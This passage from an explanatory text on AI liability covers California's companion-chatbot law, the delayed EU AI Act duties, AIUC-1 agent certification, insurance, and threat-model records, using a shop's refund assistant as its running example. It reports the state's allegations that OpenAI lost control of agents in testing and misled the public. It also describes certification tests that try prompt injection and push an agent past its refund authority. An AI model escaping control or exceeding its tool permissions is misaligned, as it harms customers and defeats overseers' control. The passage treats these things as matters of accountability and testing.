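California's Senate Bill 243, signed in October 2025, sets a minimum for companion chatbots, programs that can meet a user's social needs over many conversations. As enacted, it requires operators to have and publish a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide, which must include referring users to a crisis service. At least every three hours, operators must remind users they know to be minors that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. Someone injured by a violation can sue for their actual losses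 or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

The California law exempts bots that companies use only for customer service, so it wouldn't cover an assistant like the shop's. But a suicidal customer can still write to the shop, and a court could find that reasonable care required a plan for responding. The shop could take most of that plan from the law at little cost.

The EU AI Act has a much longer list of requirements for *high-risk* systems, which include AI for choosing job applicants or judging whether someone can repay a loan. Their developers must manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of training data, write technical documentation, and design the system to keep logs and allow human oversight. The system must also be suitably accurate and secure. A refund assistant is probably not high-risk, but a recruitment bot like Olivia would be if it ranked applicants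 in the EU.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in May EU negotiators agreed to postpone them. Monitaur, which sells AI governance software, describes the delay as a "16-month runway", which puts the new date at 2 December 2027. That is also the latest start date the European Commission proposed for these systems in November 2025. For AI built into products with their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts, the Commission proposed 2 August 2028. A company should confirm its own date in the *Official Journal*, where the EU publishes its laws, before planning around it.

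Under the EU Act, regulators presume that a company meets these duties if it follows a *harmonised standard*, one that the Commission has listed in the *Official Journal* for this purpose. This presumption gives a company more protection than negligence law gives for following custom, but it covers only the duties that the standard addresses and doesn't settle a customer's claim for compensation.

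### California's case against OpenAI

A company can also set a minimum for itself by making promises about safety. On 16 November 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards or monitoring and misled the public about its precautions. No court has ruled on these claims. The state makes them on "information and belief", which means it believes them to be true but doesn't know them first-hand.

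Bonta is suing under California's laws against unfair business practices and public nuisances. The state wants court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). OpenAI says it is isolating its tests more strictly, tightening limits on internet access, and adding monitoring.

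The state cites nearly a decade of OpenAI's own warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks as evidence against the company, and alleges that OpenAI broke its internal policies. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted to losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, although Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents.

If the court accepts this reasoning, a company that ignores its own strict policy could be worse off than one that follows a modest policy. The shop shouldn't tell customers that a person checks every refund when its code sends only some of them to an employee.

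### What a certificate covers

A company can pay outsiders to check its product. In 2025, a start-up called the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) launched AIUC-1, a private standard for AI agents. According to AIUC's *Response to Consultation*, sent to an international body of financial regulators in July 2026, external auditors assess the controls, and AIUC tests the agent and issues the certificate. Fin, a company that sells customer service agents, says on its page *AIUC-1 Certification* that the certificate is valid for 12 months, provided that testing takes place at least every three months.

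The tests cover prompt injection, harmful answers, false answers, answers outside the product's purpose, and misuse of tools. AIUC gives the example of an agent that attempts an unauthorised refund. The company would have to show the settings that restrict the refund tool, the limits on it and the records of its use. A tester would then try to make the agent exceed its authority. The shop's engineers already plan similar tests, but an outsider may try things they haven't thought of. The standard requires a company to define its categories of risk, but it mentions threat modelling only as an optional part of testing before release.

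If the model changed the day after a quarterly test, the shop's assistant could handle about 30,000 conversations before an outsider tested the new version. AIUC recommends reassessing a system after a change like this.

AIUC also writes that certification shouldn't imply a guarantee of safety or transfer accountability away from the company using the product. In its view, a supplier's certificate doesn't show that a customer has configured the product properly, so a certificate for the AI company's model would be weak evidence about the shop's refund code. UL's *AI Management System Certification Service Terms* (2026) likewise rule out any guarantee of "ongoing conformity, performance, or outcomes".

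Zeltser's *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points to several conflicts of interest. The company seeking the certificate chooses its auditor and decides which agent to submit. AIUC writes the standard, runs the tests, issues the certificate and sells insurance to certified companies. Zeltser compares this arrangement to that of the credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, which took fees from the companies they rated.

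AIUC's founders reply that certifying bad agents would cost them money through insurance losses. But AIUC does not pay the claims itself. It earns commission on a partner insurer's policies, according to Mindgard's *AIUC-1 Explained*. Part of the commission is contingent, which usually means it depends on how the policies perform. So AIUC has some reason to be strict, but less than an insurer risking its own money. A buyer should therefore ask which agent, tools and model version the audit covered, and ask to see the latest quarterly test.

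Insurance helps pay for a loss but doesn't stop a court from finding the company liable. If the shop bought cover of up to £100,000, the policy would pay for an ordinary £50,000 data leak, minus any excess. If the entire order database leaked at a cost of £5 million, the shop would still owe £4.9 million. The insurer might also refuse to pay if the shop had given false answers about its controls when it applied.

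### The threat model as evidence

In a lawsuit, the customer's lawyer can usually demand relevant documents, which may include the threat model. Suppose the assistant sends one J. Patel's address to the other in June, and the shop's threat model contains this entry from March:

> Customers with the same surname could receive each other's details. Fix when there is time.

The entry proves that the shop knew about the danger for three months and left it open. In many American states, a court can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, if a company knowingly ignored a serious danger. A better entry might read:

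> Customers with the same surname could receive each other's details. We changed the search on 12 March, and the test with two customers called Patel passed the next day. Someone who can read a customer's email can still get her order details. The owner accepted this risk on 15 March because a second identity check would turn away too many honest customers. The decision is due for review in September.

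The second entry shows that the shop knew just as much, but it also records what the shop did and why it did no more. The customer can still argue that the owner's decision was unreasonable, but the shop can point to a dated record of its reasons.

Keeping records can help the shop defend itself, although a cautious lawyer might advise writing down as little as possible to deprive the customer of some evidence. Without records, the shop would struggle to prove that it had been careful. Ignorance is also a poor defence when a court asks what the company should have known. The tugs' owner was liable whether or not it had ever considered radios. In Texas, the attorney general can respond to a consumer's complaint by asking a company for its performance measures and any "known limitations" of its system, and a company that had never looked for limitations would have little to report.

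Another option is to have a lawyer commission the analysis, because the law protects many communications made to obtain legal advice from disclosure. The protection varies between countries and doesn't cover the underlying facts. Keeping the protection can also make the document less useful, because the shop may have to restrict who reads it, and the engineers and support staff need it most.

The shop can reduce the danger by making a decision about every entry, including the roughly 25 failures it has no time to fix before release. For a minor one, the engineers might write: "Expected cost £20 a month, including customers' losses. Control would cost £400 a month. Review in six months." This is the comparison in Hand's formula, and it gives the shop a reason to wait. The comparison is much less suitable for physical injuries, because juries have sometimes punished companies that weighed the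 cost of a repair against the cost of injuries. For the car seats, the entry should record that the engineers have blocked the subject and that customers who ask about it reach a trained employee.
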